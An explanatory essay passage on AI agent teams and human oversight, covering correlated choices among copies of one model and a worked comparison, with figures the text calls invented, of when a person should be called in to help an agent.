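Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services that could complete eight of their requests. In five models, groups that shared a record of past successes left some of this capacity unused. In two of these models, giving each agent a different number to work with produced much better results than giving all nine the same number, although the agents chose each service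 about as often overall in both cases.

Engineers bring some variety to a team without anybody planning it, since they have worked on different systems and rarely look at the same screen at the same moment. Without that variety, three repair agents that read the same report that one server has room may all send work to it and overload it. A designer can easily add variety by changing what each agent sees or by using different models.

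These experiments show that groups of agents can fail at problems a single agent handles, and that structure can repair much of the damage. But none of them gave agents a breakdown that was new to both the agents and their designers. It is still unknown whether agents can reorganize themselves when their structure is wrong for the situation. To find out for its own team, a company would need to run surprise drills with and without its people.

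### Three designs compared

A company can leave the agent alone, have a person involved in every case, or call a person in when the agent reaches its limits. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a year. It succeeds in 99 percent of the 980 ordinary ones and in half of the 20 that fall during a disturbance. A person who is involved in a case spoils 2 percent of successes, notices 60 percent of failures and rescues 80 percent of those. In the third design, the agent calls her in for 80 percent of the disturbed cases and, unnecessarily, for 2 percent of the ordinary ones. (These figures are invented too.)

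| Design | Failures in ordinary cases | Failures in disturbances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 9.8 | 10.0 | 19.8 |
| Person always involved | 24.5 | 5.4 | 29.9 |
| Person called in at the limits | 10.1 | 6.3 | 16.4 |

Calling a person in gives the fewest failures overall. Involving her in every case gives the fewest failures during disturbances, and would be the better choice if a failure during a disturbance is more than about 16 times as bad as one at other times. It also requires the most human work of any design, since she has to look at 1,000 cases instead of about 36.

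The third design depends heavily on the agent calling for help when it needs to. If the agent recognizes only one disturbed case in five, the total rises to 19.2, hardly better than when the agent works alone. An agent that mistakes a strange situation for a familiar one will not ask for help, and Waymo's software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone. The company should therefore let something other than the agent trigger the call as well. For a driverless car, that could be a list of planned road closures or a message from the police. For the overnight copy, it could be the old database's count of edits.

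The person also has to be able to help when an agent calls her. If her skill has faded from disuse and she rescues only 40 percent of the failures she notices, the total is 18.4. If one disturbance makes many agents call at once, she will reach only some of them, as Waymo's remote staff found. The agents need a safe way to wait, and stopping is not always safe, because a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard.

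Leaving the agent alone makes sense where failures do little harm or are easy to undo, or where drills show that people rescue very little. Constant human involvement suits a small number of irreversible decisions, if the person has time to think about each one. It also suits a new agent, because the company can record what the agent proposed, what the person changed and which of them was right. The company can then replay those cases on a copy of the system to get real values for *p*, *w*, *d* and *r*.

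The company can use different designs for different parts of the job. In the overnight copy, the agent could add workers up to its limit without asking anyone, but an engineer would always have to approve the deletion of the old database. The system would call her if that database received new edits, or an hour before the agent was due to run out of workers. If later drills showed that a second agent handled slow workers as well as she did, the company could stop waking her for that problem. It should still wake her for new edits until something else had proved able to catch them.
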